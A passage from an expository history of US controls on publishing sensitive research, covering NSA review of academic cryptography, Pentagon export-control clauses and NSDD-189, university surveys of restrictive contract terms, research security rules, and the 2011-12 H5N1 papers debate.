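The clause required the grantee to notify the NSF immediately of any data, information or materials from the project that might require classification, so Adleman had to make the first judgement. The clause did not list sensitive topics, and NSA staff had earlier refused to tell Hellman which areas to avoid. A researcher without access to secret work would therefore have to guess which results resembled it.

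The grantee had to give the NSF the option of reviewing any "potentially classifiable" result before publishing or circulating it. Other papers were exempt, so the government would not see a dangerous result before publication if its author failed to recognise the danger. The NSF would refer cryptography results to the NSA, whose funding Adleman had just declined.

The grantee then had to wait, but only if the government finished its review within sixty days of the NSF receiving the material, so the NSA could not block a paper just by failing to answer. The presidential order then in force gave the classifying agency thirty days, so the longer period presumably left time for the NSF to read the material itself. Sixty days is short compared with the time a mathematics journal takes to print an article, but the clause also covered other kinds of dissemination, and researchers usually give talks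 and send manuscripts to colleagues long before publication.

If the NSA classified the result, the grantee had to help secure "all related notes and papers". The clause offered no appeal or compensation, and it did not cover what would happen to the rest of the project or to students working on it. It set no penalty of its own, but a grantee who published the result anyway could face up to ten years in prison under an existing federal law against knowingly publishing classified information about codes.

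The legal basis for this review was weak. President Carter's order on classification required an "employee or contractor" to refer sensitive information but did not mention grantees. The NSF's own rules from January 1980 applied the duty only to its employees. The order also barred officials from classifying basic research that was not clearly related to national security. By September 1980 the office that oversaw classification had handled no cases under the referral procedure. Adleman's award therefore created, by agreement, a duty that the order had not clearly imposed. President Reagan's replacement order of April 1982 explicitly included grantees.

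Donald Langenberg, the NSF's acting director, had announced the referral policy in *Science* and *Nature* in November 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *A threat to US research freedom?* pointed out that the policy covered every field the NSF supported, not only cryptography. Langenberg said that the NSF had never had its results classified and did not expect to, but the newspaper objected to the possibility itself because scientists had never debated it.

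### MIT asks for different terms

MIT, where Rivest worked, refused to accept the wording in Adleman's award. It said the clause conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research and was unnecessary. MIT already sent its cryptography results to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to other experts for technical comment.

MIT's practice probably gave the NSA more information than the clause did, because it covered all the results and did not rely on authors to spot the sensitive ones. But it gave the NSA no right to delay publication. MIT and the NSF negotiated a different reporting requirement, and Rivest received a grant on September 25, 1981, more than nine months after Adleman received his. Wallerstein records that both sides were satisfied but does not give the new wording, so it is unclear whether any of the sixty-day wait survived. MIT was able to change a standard condition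 before signing, but a less well-known university might have found it harder to hold out for nine months.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

While the NSF was writing its clause, the Public Cryptography Study Group was working on a system that would cover researchers regardless of who funded them. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, had set up the group with NSF money after the dispute over Davida's device. Its nine members included Davida, the NSA's general counsel Daniel Schwartz, university administrators, and mathematicians and computer scientists from the professional societies. The first chairman, Werner Baum, had been chancellor of Davida's campus when the secrecy order arrived.

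None of the members sought a security clearance for this work, so they couldn't examine the evidence behind the NSA's fears. Schwartz suggested that they assume for the time being that published cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. In May 1980 they voted seven to one to design a system of prior restraint on that basis, and to decide later whether they wanted it. The House Committee on Government Operations complained that the members were accepting the danger without evidence. Nobody had given them a 1978 Justice Department opinion that questioned existing export limits on cryptographic ideas.

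The group first considered a compulsory system, in which every cryptography paper would go to the NSA. It rejected the idea partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed, and partly because it expected researchers to cooperate more willingly with a voluntary scheme. Denning (1981), in *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*, printed the group's report in a computing journal, *Communications of the ACM*. The scheme was to run as a trial and worked as follows:

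1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and define the topics it wanted to see.
2. It would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
3. It would return each manuscript promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it proposed, and explain them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
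5. The author and the journal could still ignore the advice.

Under an earlier, stricter draft, the committee would have advised the NSA on whether the government should go on to restrain publication.

Davida was the only member to reject the final proposal and wrote a minority report against any restraints. He objected that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He had told Congress that the new microprocessors could turn almost abstract ideas into machines "overnight". He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report as evidence that the country needed controls. The Adleman clause lends the first fear some support, since the NSF had made review mandatory for one grantee while the group was still debating a voluntary scheme.

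The NSF's advisers in mathematics and computing were also opposed. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported in June 1981 that they wanted researchers to inform the NSA of their papers' contents without asking for its approval. The NSA would then have to take legal action to stop publication. The advisers also wanted "clean separation" between decisions about funding and decisions about security, because they feared that secrecy rules would spread to other fields.

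The two schemes differed less in practice than the argument implies, because authors could ignore the NSA under the Study Group's scheme too. But an author who asks for an opinion normally waits for it, and may feel awkward about rejecting it. Under the advisers' plan, the NSA would have to act first and justify itself in court. It had little law to rely on, which is one reason it preferred the voluntary scheme.

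### Why few papers caused trouble, and why one might

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the Study Group's procedure, a respectable number for a field that published fewer than a hundred a year. The NSA thought that two of them affected national security, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how these cases were resolved. These figures do not show how many sensitive papers existed, since an author who expected trouble could choose not to take part.

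Cryptography suited this kind of review unusually well. Wallerstein, writing for a National Academies panel on scientific secrecy in general, pointed out that the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. The NSA understood the mathematics and used it every day, so it could judge a paper quickly and competently, and it rarely found a problem. An agency reviewing papers on lasers or computer chips would face far more of them, and would often know less about the likely uses than the researchers did.

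The NSA was still not satisfied because it feared a "blockbuster", a paper so far ahead of existing knowledge that its release would seriously damage national security. One paper could expose years of messages because governments keep code machines in service for decades. Some American machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030. Inman told Congress that outside researchers had so far produced nothing the government had not already found, but that NSA staff worried about how far the same people might get in ten years.

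The procedure was badly suited to catching such a paper. Journal editors and reviewers received the manuscript at the same time as the NSA, and by then many colleagues would already know the result. Hellman thought researchers facing censorship would "give 100 talks before they submit it for publication". RSA had spread in a similar way. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, the inventors offered to post a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one. Reviewing the proposal had not caught RSA because Rivest's application was too general, and reviewing the manuscript would have been too late. The NSA also expected the problem to grow as companies hired more cryptographers.

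### What became of the scheme and of the NSA's grants

Sources disagree about how long the voluntary scheme lasted. In 1996 the National Research Council described it as still in effect, with only a few requests for changes and apparently no long-term chilling effect on academic research. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Perhaps nobody formally abolished it and authors just stopped sending papers. The scheme depended on a small community keeping up the habit, and the field grew too large for that.

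Inman also came to think that the danger had been smaller than the NSA feared. Encryption spread more slowly than expected, so the NSA could still read more foreign traffic than it had predicted. Inman credited weak demand outside governments for this and did not credit the review scheme. The NSA's fears may still have been reasonable in 1980. By 2014 Inman was more worried about thieves stealing American secrets from poorly protected computers, and said that the question would now be how quickly strong encryption could reach users.

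The NSA did get a grant programme, which made its first awards in the 1982 fiscal year, including one jointly with the NSF. Under a law of December 1981, still in force in the US Code's *Cryptologic research grant program* (2020), the director may approve an application only after finding that the award is "clearly consistent with the national security". This test applies to the award and gives the NSA no power over later papers. The NSA can refuse to fund a topic, but an applicant it turns down can try another funder.

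An internal NSA history from 1981 admitted that the agency supplied only "a little" of the money for unclassified academic cryptography. Most came from the NSF, the Office of Naval Research and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. The history called this government money a "wedge" that nobody had yet driven with much force. It complained that grant officials came largely from universities and sympathised with academic freedom. In *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, ianG (2015) presented this passage alongside newer funding figures from Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis.

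In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), Rogaway examined papers from CRYPTO, a leading annual conference, that acknowledged outside funding from American sources. Fewer than 15% of them acknowledged Defense Department money between 2000 and 2010, compared with 25% in 2011 and 65% from 2012 to 2015. Rogaway argues that cryptographers have failed to resist mass surveillance and blames part of the failure on their funders.

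The figures show that defence money quickly became common, but not that it came with secrecy terms. The conference had accepted all of these papers for open publication. Many cryptographers combine several grants, so a paper that acknowledges Defense Department funding may also have NSF money. Rogaway is also an advocate on this question. The funding notes on Rogaway's web page, *Current Funding*, urge faculty and students to refuse all Defense Department money.

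### What the NSA kept out of print

The clearest cases of suppressed work came from informal requests. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician and a founding editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House Committee on Government Operations in March 1980 that the NSA had kept three articles out of the journal in three years. Robert Morris of Bell Labs withdrew an accepted article on breaking an obsolete cipher machine, evidently after a visit from NSA staff. Scientists at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, dropped a paper on prime numbers related to RSA after someone pressured their superiors.

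The third article was Deavours's own, about how Polish mathematicians had broken the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. Deavours sent it to the NSA and asked for comments within two weeks. About three months later the agency asked Deavours not to publish because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to agree, but "wanted a decent reason". These accounts come from Deavours alone. The cases predate the Study Group's scheme, and none seems to have involved a grant condition. The authors gave way out of goodwill or because their employers told them to.

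The grant conditions held back much less. Wallerstein mentions no result that the government classified under the Adleman clause. Adleman was unsure of his funding for some months, and Rivest for longer, but both received NSF grants and neither had to switch to NSA funding. The two papers that worried the NSA under the voluntary scheme may have lost some material before publication, though Wallerstein does not say what changed.

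The NSA's influence on proposals is harder to measure. Funding agencies often don't have to explain why they reject an application, and the Office of Naval Research had agreed to coordinate its grants with the NSA. A researcher whose proposal was rejected because of the NSA would probably never know. In 1996 the NSA tried to stop Rogaway from receiving an NSF award for young faculty. Rogaway found out only because Dana Latch, the NSF programme manager who refused the NSA's request, was annoyed by it and told him. Pasta and Weingarten had insisted in 1977 that the NSA could advise the NSF but not give it orders, and this rule still protected Rogaway in 1996.

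Rogaway believes that the larger effect is on the choice of subjects, and that cryptography for protecting ordinary people's privacy has fared badly because funders don't want it to advance. Rogaway acknowledges that Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, is an obvious counterexample, since it received money from DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the State Department.

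## Publication and nationality clauses in export-controlled research

The NSA could keep track of cryptography because only a few dozen people published in it. In the early 1980s the Defense Department tried to control unclassified results across much larger fields, including optics, new materials and computer chips. Officials believed Soviet engineers were learning from American ones. According to the Congressional Research Service (1983), they complained that American scientists were presenting defence-related work at conferences without regard to who was attending from Communist countries. The department paid for much of the research that worried it, so it could set the terms itself instead of asking the NSF to.

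### Papers withdrawn at San Diego

Export controls had mostly dealt with goods. In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, argued that the government should concentrate on the know-how for designing and making advanced products. Congress wrote this idea into law in 1979 and told the Defense Department to list the critical technologies. The list grew to about 700 pages and was at least partly secret, so researchers could not check whether it covered their subject. Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* gives a sample of the department's sensitive topics, which includes artificial intelligence for planning targets and interpreting photographs.

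In August 1982 the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers was about to open a conference in San Diego on laser communications and infrared optics. The night before, the Commerce Department sent a telegram warning that some talks might break the export rules. The next morning, Defense Department officials called authors one by one into a hotel room and asked whether a defence agency had sponsored their work and whether they had clearance for the paper. An engineer from an industrial laboratory told Physics Today that nobody had asked authors to withdraw, but that the penalties for breaking export law were frightening enough to make them do so. Authors withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers.

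Other counts are lower. A later National Academies list of such incidents gives 100 of 700, and a press report, *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, gives more than 90 of about 500. One author in the press report, Sakai, taught physics at the University of Massachusetts and studied the atmosphere with government money. Sakai said that everything in the papers was either already in the open literature or a result of the group's own experiment.

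Six months later, a meeting of the Optical Society of America and the IEEE lost its session on military uses of optical fibres. An Army scientist had submitted a paper for clearance about four months before the meeting and withdrew it when the Army labelled the subject sensitive. The other speakers then withdrew too. Hughes Aircraft displayed a fibre-guided system that might suit an Army anti-tank missile in the meeting's exhibition hall, and the Army did not complain.

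The threats worked, but the government might have had trouble carrying them out. A panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, examined the law in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). A licensing system that covers speech is a prior restraint, and the panel thought it might well be unconstitutional to use export rules to stop a scientist from telling colleagues about an experiment or publishing it in an American journal. Justice Department lawyers had recently reached a similar view.

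Contract terms offered a way round this problem because, as the panel observed, the constitutional limits apply with less force when the government funds the research and the recipient has agreed to the controls beforehand. In January 1982 another Defense Science Board task force had proposed using contracts this way. A project manager and the university would settle at the start whether papers from the project needed review. The department would then have thirty to sixty days to read each one. If it found sensitive information, the author would have to change the paper or apply for an export licence, even to publish in the United States.

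Universities rarely dealt with export licences at the time. The State Department's licensing office handled 35,800 applications in the 1981 fiscal year, and its officials guessed that at most five to ten a year involved universities.

### The Corson panel's "grey areas"

Corson's panel concluded that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, much of it useful to its armed forces, but that universities and open scientific communication had supplied very little of it. The panel had received secret intelligence, so unlike the Public Cryptography Study Group, it did not have to take the danger on trust. It worried more about the know-how a visitor could gain by working on a project for a long time than about printed papers.

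The panel recommended leaving all university research unrestricted unless the technology met every one of four conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
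- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Some research might meet all four conditions without deserving classification. The panel called these cases grey areas and expected few of them. Its example was work on large-scale integrated circuits, in which campus research could merge directly into manufacturing methods with possible military uses.

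In grey areas, the panel would allow written agreements to impose at most two kinds of restriction. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from taking part in the funded project, but could not keep them out of university buildings or any course. It could also ask to see specified manuscripts when the authors sent them to a publisher and would then have sixty days to seek changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel wanted agencies to count these restrictions regularly and not to use the export regulations in grey areas.

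The panel's sixty-day period matches the one in the NSF's clause for Leonard Adleman, but the panel's version was much milder. Adleman had to guess which results were sensitive and withhold them until the review ended. Under the panel's terms, the agreement would specify which manuscripts the agency could see, and the author could send them to the agency and a journal on the same day.

The fourth condition would have ruled out many candidates. The gas centrifuge would probably have failed it until West Germany and the Netherlands adopted their own secrecy rules.

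### The universities refuse

The Pentagon began to act before the panel reported. On September 21, 1982, Richard DeLauer, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told the armed services to require an advance copy of every paper from basic research under new and renewed contracts and grants. He stressed that the review was for comment, not approval. The following April, a forum of university presidents and defence officials endorsed the panel's principles and agreed that contracts should specify any controls.

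By March 1984 the Pentagon wanted more control over publication and proposed three levels of it, which Physics Today's *Pentagon lowers heat on science secrecy* describes. Researchers would send the Pentagon a copy of an ordinary paper when they submitted it to a journal. They would send papers on "sensitive" basic research sixty days before submission, and the Pentagon could ask for changes. They would send papers on sensitive applied research ninety days before submission, and the Pentagon could alter or stop them. The Pentagon said that less than 1% of the basic research it supported was sensitive.

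In April the presidents of Stanford, MIT and the California Institute of Technology wrote to DeLauer and George Keyworth, the president's science adviser. They said their institutions could not accept a contract that required government approval of publication. All three were among the ten universities that received the most defence research money. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard and many other universities would also refuse militarily sensitive work on these terms.

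It is hard to know how many would have kept their word. In another article the Crimson found that Harvard had turned down only one grant under the stricter terms that federal agencies were then introducing, an Environmental Protection Agency grant that would have let the government direct the research. But the Pentagon wanted the services of particular engineers whom the universities employed, so it had more to lose than in nuclear physics, where the government owned the materials and physicists had nowhere else to go.

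The department was also divided. DeLauer called restrictions on unclassified research "crazy" and feared that contracts officers would label too much of it sensitive. Edith Martin, DeLauer's deputy, had fiercely defended the sensitive category in April. At a House hearing on May 24, 1984, Martin departed from a prepared text and read a policy that abolished the category for fundamental research. Keyworth had pushed the Pentagon to reach a decision.

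President Reagan adopted nearly the same words in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic or applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers normally publish and share widely. The products of such research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at a university, the agency must classify it, and should decide whether to do so before making the award. The directive allows no other restriction "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

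Universities therefore got more freedom than Corson's panel had recommended, but not all of them were pleased with how they got it. Paul Gray, MIT's president, had thought the panel's proposal a workable middle ground and worried that the Pentagon might now classify more research. Leo Young, a Pentagon research official, considered the four conditions excellent in concept but impractical, because they left too much to the judgement of contracts officers. Corson had come to a similar view by 1984. He told Congress that agencies kept extending the grey category to new areas, and that the only workable choice might be between open and classified research.

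The exception for statutes weakened the directive from the start, because the export laws are statutes. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, pointed out in a covering memorandum that agencies could still control unclassified information under powers granted by Congress. Physics Today later described the memorandum as part of a loophole. Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, welcomed the directive in Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* but warned that its value would depend on how the Commerce Department rewrote its export rules. There was reason for caution, since only months earlier the Pentagon had placed curbs on about thirty more papers by the same optics society, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark*.

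### How a university loses the exclusion

The export rules now contain a fundamental research exclusion based on the same definition. A university is protected only while it is free to publish, and it can lose that protection by signing a contract that restricts publication. When the Commerce Department drafted its version, COGR and other academic groups objected that a clause of this kind contradicted the directive.

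*Restrictions on Research Awards*, which a joint task force of the Association of American Universities (AAU) and COGR wrote and the two organizations sent to the White House in 2004, illustrates the mechanism with a case. A professor does basic research on remote sensing, which is on the State Department's list of military technologies. Suppose two of the professor's doctoral students are foreign citizens without permanent residence.

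1. The professor intends to publish everything, so the work counts as fundamental research. The students can join without a licence.
2. A Defense Department contract arrives with a clause called Disclosure of Information. In its 1991 wording, the contractor may not release any unclassified information about the contract without the contracting officer's written approval, and must ask at least 45 days in advance. Information already in the public domain is exempt.
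3. The university signs. Under the State Department's rules, its research no longer counts as fundamental if the university or its researchers accept such restrictions on publication. It loses the exclusion on signing, even if the officer later approves every paper.
4. The project's unpublished results become controlled technical data. Showing them to a foreign student in the professor's own laboratory is a "deemed export", which the law treats like sending them abroad.
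5. The university must obtain State Department licences before the students can work with the data. This can take weeks, months or, in some cases, years.

A contracting officer may want a publication clause only to read papers before they appear, but a university that accepts the clause also accepts a restriction on researchers' nationality that the contract doesn't state. A professor who overlooks this restriction can face criminal charges, as John Roth of the University of Tennessee did.

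The exclusion also covers only what the university produces. In another of the Task Force's cases, a small company with Army funding wanted help with components for ground-effect machines, vehicles that travel on a cushion of air. It planned to give the university export-controlled data. Foreign members of the team, including the British professor in charge, would need licences to see that data, whatever the contract's publication terms.

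Some universities have had the disclosure clause deleted, usually by giving the sponsor thirty days to review and comment. The Task Force recommends a fixed time limit and a narrow purpose for these reviews. A government reviewer should look only for classified information, and a company only for its own confidential information or threats to its patent rights.

Even a review without a veto may put a university's exclusion at risk. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), a university loses the exclusion if results are reviewed for sensitive information before publication. On that reading, the sixty-day review that Corson's panel proposed would have brought export rules into the grey areas the panel wanted to keep them out of.

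### Counting the "troublesome clauses"

From 2001, university administrators told COGR and the AAU that they were seeing more of these clauses. The associations asked twenty public and private universities to record in an online form every restrictive clause they encountered and how the negotiation ended. The survey ran from August 2003 to February 2004. The same universities repeated it for the second half of 2007, and the associations published the results in *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008). Both times, the associations left out entries unrelated to science and security.

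| | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses analysed | 138 | 180 |
| Disclosure of Information clause | 47 | 44 |
| Other publication restrictions | 58 | 47 |
| Limits on foreign nationals | 29 | 26 |
| Export control clauses | no separate count | 26 |
| Other limits on access or sharing | 4 | 37 |
| **Outcome:** accepted as written | 40 | 38 |
| Renegotiated | 60 | 84 |
| University rejected the award | 15 | 16 |
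| Still pending or other | 23 | 42 |

Excluding unfinished cases, universities negotiated new wording for 52% of the clauses in the first survey and 61% in the second. They turned down about one award in eight. Renegotiation did not always remove the restriction, and some universities accepted wording they considered only tolerable.

In 2007 only three universities accepted the disclosure clause as written, a total of eleven times, and all three had secure facilities and policies that allowed restricted work. Most of the others had formal policies against such work. According to *Security versus Openness* in Issues in Science and Technology, MIT had turned back several federal awards that labelled research sensitive and would have allowed only American citizens access.

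In 2007, 37 of the 44 disclosure clauses reached universities through defense contractors. The clause requires contractors to put a similar requirement into every subcontract. A company that builds a radar under strict rules and hires a university to study the underlying physics therefore passes the same rules on to the university, whether or not anyone at the Pentagon intended it.

Of the 74 cases in the first survey with a recorded duration, 55 took more than a month to negotiate and three took more than six months. One university spent seven months settling the publication terms of a multimillion-dollar subcontract, then learned that the Defense Department would not allow foreign nationals on the project. The university had said at the proposal stage that it could not accept restrictions on publication or on foreign nationals. During such negotiations, a professor may be unable to hire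 students, and a thesis may be delayed.

The 2007 survey also found restrictions spreading from contracts to eight grants and seven cooperative agreements. Such terms are harder to justify in a grant than in a contract. One grant gave the government up to sixty days to review a manuscript and submit objections. The Department of Homeland Security told grant recipients to protect "sensitive but unclassified" information that they might produce themselves. A Defense Department fellowship for unclassified basic research required a secret security clearance, which excluded nearly all foreign scientists.

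The surveys are good evidence that agencies often ignored Directive 189, but weaker evidence of how common the problem was, because the associations did not report how many awards arrived without such clauses. Both associations were lobbying against the clauses at the time. Universities also read the same wording differently. In 2007, Maryland reported 33 instances and Texas A&M reported none. The rise in reported instances from 138 to 180 came entirely from export control clauses and other limits on access, while publication restrictions fell from 105 to 91. COGR and the AAU acknowledge that a better survey form and more alert administrators may explain part of the increase.

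### The Defense Department's corrections

On June 26, 2008, John Young, the undersecretary of defense for acquisition, sent the armed services a memo reminding them of Directive 189. It said the department would not restrict the disclosure of basic and applied research results unless the research was classified or a statute, regulation or executive order required it. Senior officials would have to approve exceptions. The AAU says the survey results helped to prompt the memo. In 2010 Young's successor, Ashton Carter, sent a nearly identical one. The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, could not tell why a second memo was needed. A likely reason is that contracting officers were still writing restrictive clauses.

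The department eventually changed the clause, which since 2013 has exempted fundamental research, but only if the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project qualifies. The revised clause cites Directive 189. The University of Texas at El Paso's *Federal Clauses that May be Problematic* tells staff to treat a project as restricted if it involves protected defence information and the university has no such written determination. The university has to get the determination before work starts, and may have to get it through the company that hired it.

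### Controlled information and research security

Directive 189 was supposed to leave nothing between open and classified research, but a middle category has since developed. In 2008 the White House decided to replace "sensitive but unclassified" and similar labels with a single one, "controlled unclassified information". President Obama re-established the system by executive order in 2010, and a regulation followed in 2016. The category covers information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect, including much export-controlled data.

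The label brings detailed computer security requirements in defence contracts, and in November 2025 the Defense Department began phasing in a certification scheme to check that contractors meet them. The department treats fundamental research and controlled defence information as mutually exclusive, so openly published work should be exempt. But if one component of a project is controlled, the university may have to separate that part from the rest or run the whole project under restrictions. In 2019 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, urged the NSF to support the directive's principles and to discourage the use of new categories of controlled information to restrict basic research.

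Research security rules focus more on scientists' foreign ties than on their papers. In January 2021, a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-33 required agencies to standardise what applicants disclose about foreign funding and appointments. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science money must run a research security programme. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people in "malign" foreign talent recruitment programmes from federal research awards and requires security training for researchers. The Defense Department published a scheme in 2023 for judging the risk in an applicant's foreign connections, and the NSF announced a similar review in 2024, starting with quantum science.

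None of these measures amended Directive 189. They coexist with it because they mostly govern who may receive the money, while the directive covers how research is conducted and reported once it is under way. A chemist who hides a paid post at a Chinese university can lose a grant even if all the results were going to be public. OMB's proposed ban on collaboration with certain foreign entities, now frozen, would extend this approach to grants in general.

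Such rules are narrower than a ban by nationality because they depend on a person's commitments, but foreign-born scientists may not feel much difference. They also do little about the risk that most concerned Corson's panel, that a student would learn a technique honestly in the laboratory and take it home.

### How Britain handles foreign researchers

Britain separates publication from nationality more clearly than the United States does. Its export rules exempt "basic scientific research", which means work done mainly to gain knowledge and not primarily aimed at a practical goal. The American exclusion also covers applied research if the researchers are free to publish. A British engineer with a practical aim may therefore need a licence to send controlled technology abroad, even after promising to publish openly. In 2012, Dutch officials decided that a similar European exemption did not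 cover influenza papers and required an export licence for them.

But British export law has no general equivalent of the deemed export. A professor in Manchester does not normally need a licence to share controlled data with a foreign student in the same laboratory, unless there is reason to think the information will help a weapons programme abroad. The government checks the student instead. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which began in 2007, postgraduate students from most countries need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa to study certain sensitive subjects. Britain extended the scheme to visiting researchers in 2021. Citizens of the European Union, the United States and several other allies are exempt.

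The check applies no matter who funds the research, so a British university cannot avoid it by refusing a grant or striking out a clause. An American university can often keep foreign students on a project by insisting on its freedom to publish, but it has to read every subcontract to make sure it still has that freedom.

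## Redaction and communication plans for dual-use biology

In October 2011 the US government began to consider whether two influenza studies it had funded were too dangerous to publish in full. Defence contracts officers who worried about a project could write a restriction into the agreement before the work started. But these experiments were already over, the papers were with journals, and the government had no general policy on what to do with them.

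### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu began infecting people in 1997. It rarely spreads between people but is often fatal. By February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths. In 2006 an NIH panel called for research on how the virus might come to spread between people. The NIH then funded projects led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that the panel had looked closely at laboratory safety, but that worries about misuse "didn't really surface".

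Both teams produced forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as a model for people. Fouchier described the results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. His team sent its paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka's sent its paper to the British journal *Nature*. According to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2013), the NIH did not know how sensitive the results were until the teams submitted the manuscripts.

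On October 12, eight members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) received the papers by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The government had set up the board of scientists, lawyers and security specialists after the anthrax letters of 2001. The board had reviewed work on the 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and supported full publication. This time the members argued for more than five weeks. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction at first but came to believe that the experiments were too easy to repeat.

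On November 21 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let others repeat the work. Approved scientists and health officials would receive the missing details separately. The board also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the research and their safety precautions more fully. It had never before recommended restricting a paper.

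The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, adopted this advice in December but could only ask others to follow it. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority over publication. HHS had none over journals, and in 2005 a journal had published a paper on botulinum toxin even though HHS tried to discourage publication. This time, *Science* and *Nature* agreed to delay publication. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and dozens of colleagues suspended similar experiments for sixty days, and they eventually extended the pause to a year.

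"The United States funded this research and then wanted to censor it," David Fidler, a professor of international law, told *Nature* in an article reprinted by *Scientific American*. At a hearing printed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), Senator Susan Collins drew the opposite lesson from the funding, that taxpayers had a right to expect their money would not help terrorists.

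### Why the government could not share the details selectively

The board's plan required a way to give the full papers only to people who needed them. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, told the board in March 2012 that export rules and freedom-of-information laws in other countries made it impossible to set up such a system quickly.

Freedom-of-information laws let people demand government records, so a health ministry that received the full papers might have to give them to anyone who asked. In the United States, an agency can generally refuse such a request on national security grounds only if the information is classified. But classifying the details would have kept them from most of the foreign health officials who were supposed to use them.

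Export rules created a similar problem. The Commerce Department's control list includes H5N1, and details that the authors withheld for security reasons would probably fall outside the fundamental research exclusion. Kawaoka might then have needed a licence to email them to a laboratory in Indonesia, or even to discuss them with a foreign colleague in Wisconsin. Scientists can therefore share a finding freely if they publish all of it, but if they withhold part of it, they may need permission for each person with whom they share that part.

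Gottron and Shea list several practical questions that nobody had settled, including who would store the restricted information, how scientists who entered the field later would apply for it, and what would happen to someone who passed it on. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on". The editors of *Nature* announced that they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access in future. The editor of *Science* supported an international system for controlled access.

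Influenza research also depends on countries sending virus samples abroad. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO members agreed on a framework that linked sharing samples to receiving benefits from the research. A country such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, might see redaction as a broken promise and stop sending samples. At a WHO meeting in February 2012, a group made up mostly of academic influenza researchers recommended publishing both papers in full.

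### The board changes its mind

The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. By then, members understood that redaction was no longer a real option, so they had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not at all. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarifications. HHS accepted the advice on April 20. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and Fouchier's appeared in *Science* on June 22.

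NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. Its members no longer thought the papers would help someone misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought health officials could use the findings to watch for worrying changes in wild viruses, and that withholding the findings would damage international cooperation. The minority agreed about cooperation but believed Fouchier's virus was probably as harmful as its parent. It also doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the findings, and feared they might distract officials from more important changes in wild viruses.

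The board's vote for publication is weak evidence that it thought Fouchier's paper was safe. Paul Keim, its acting chairman, said that even members of the majority were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was. He and several others would have preferred controlled access if it had been available. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, had seen no new data that reduced the concern. Michael Osterholm, a University of Minnesota public health researcher who also voted against it, complained to the NIH that the meeting had been one-sided and mostly about "how to get out of this difficult situation". The NIH official who oversaw the board rejected his criticisms.

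The two sides also disagreed about how deadly H5N1 was in people, as *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes. More than half of the confirmed patients had died. Peter Palese, an influenza researcher, argued that this overstated the death rate because the count missed people with mild or symptomless infections. Osterholm and a colleague replied that blood surveys supported a death rate between 30% and 80%. Even a much lower rate could be catastrophic in a virus that spread easily, since the 1918 pandemic killed at least 50 million people with a death rate of about 2%.

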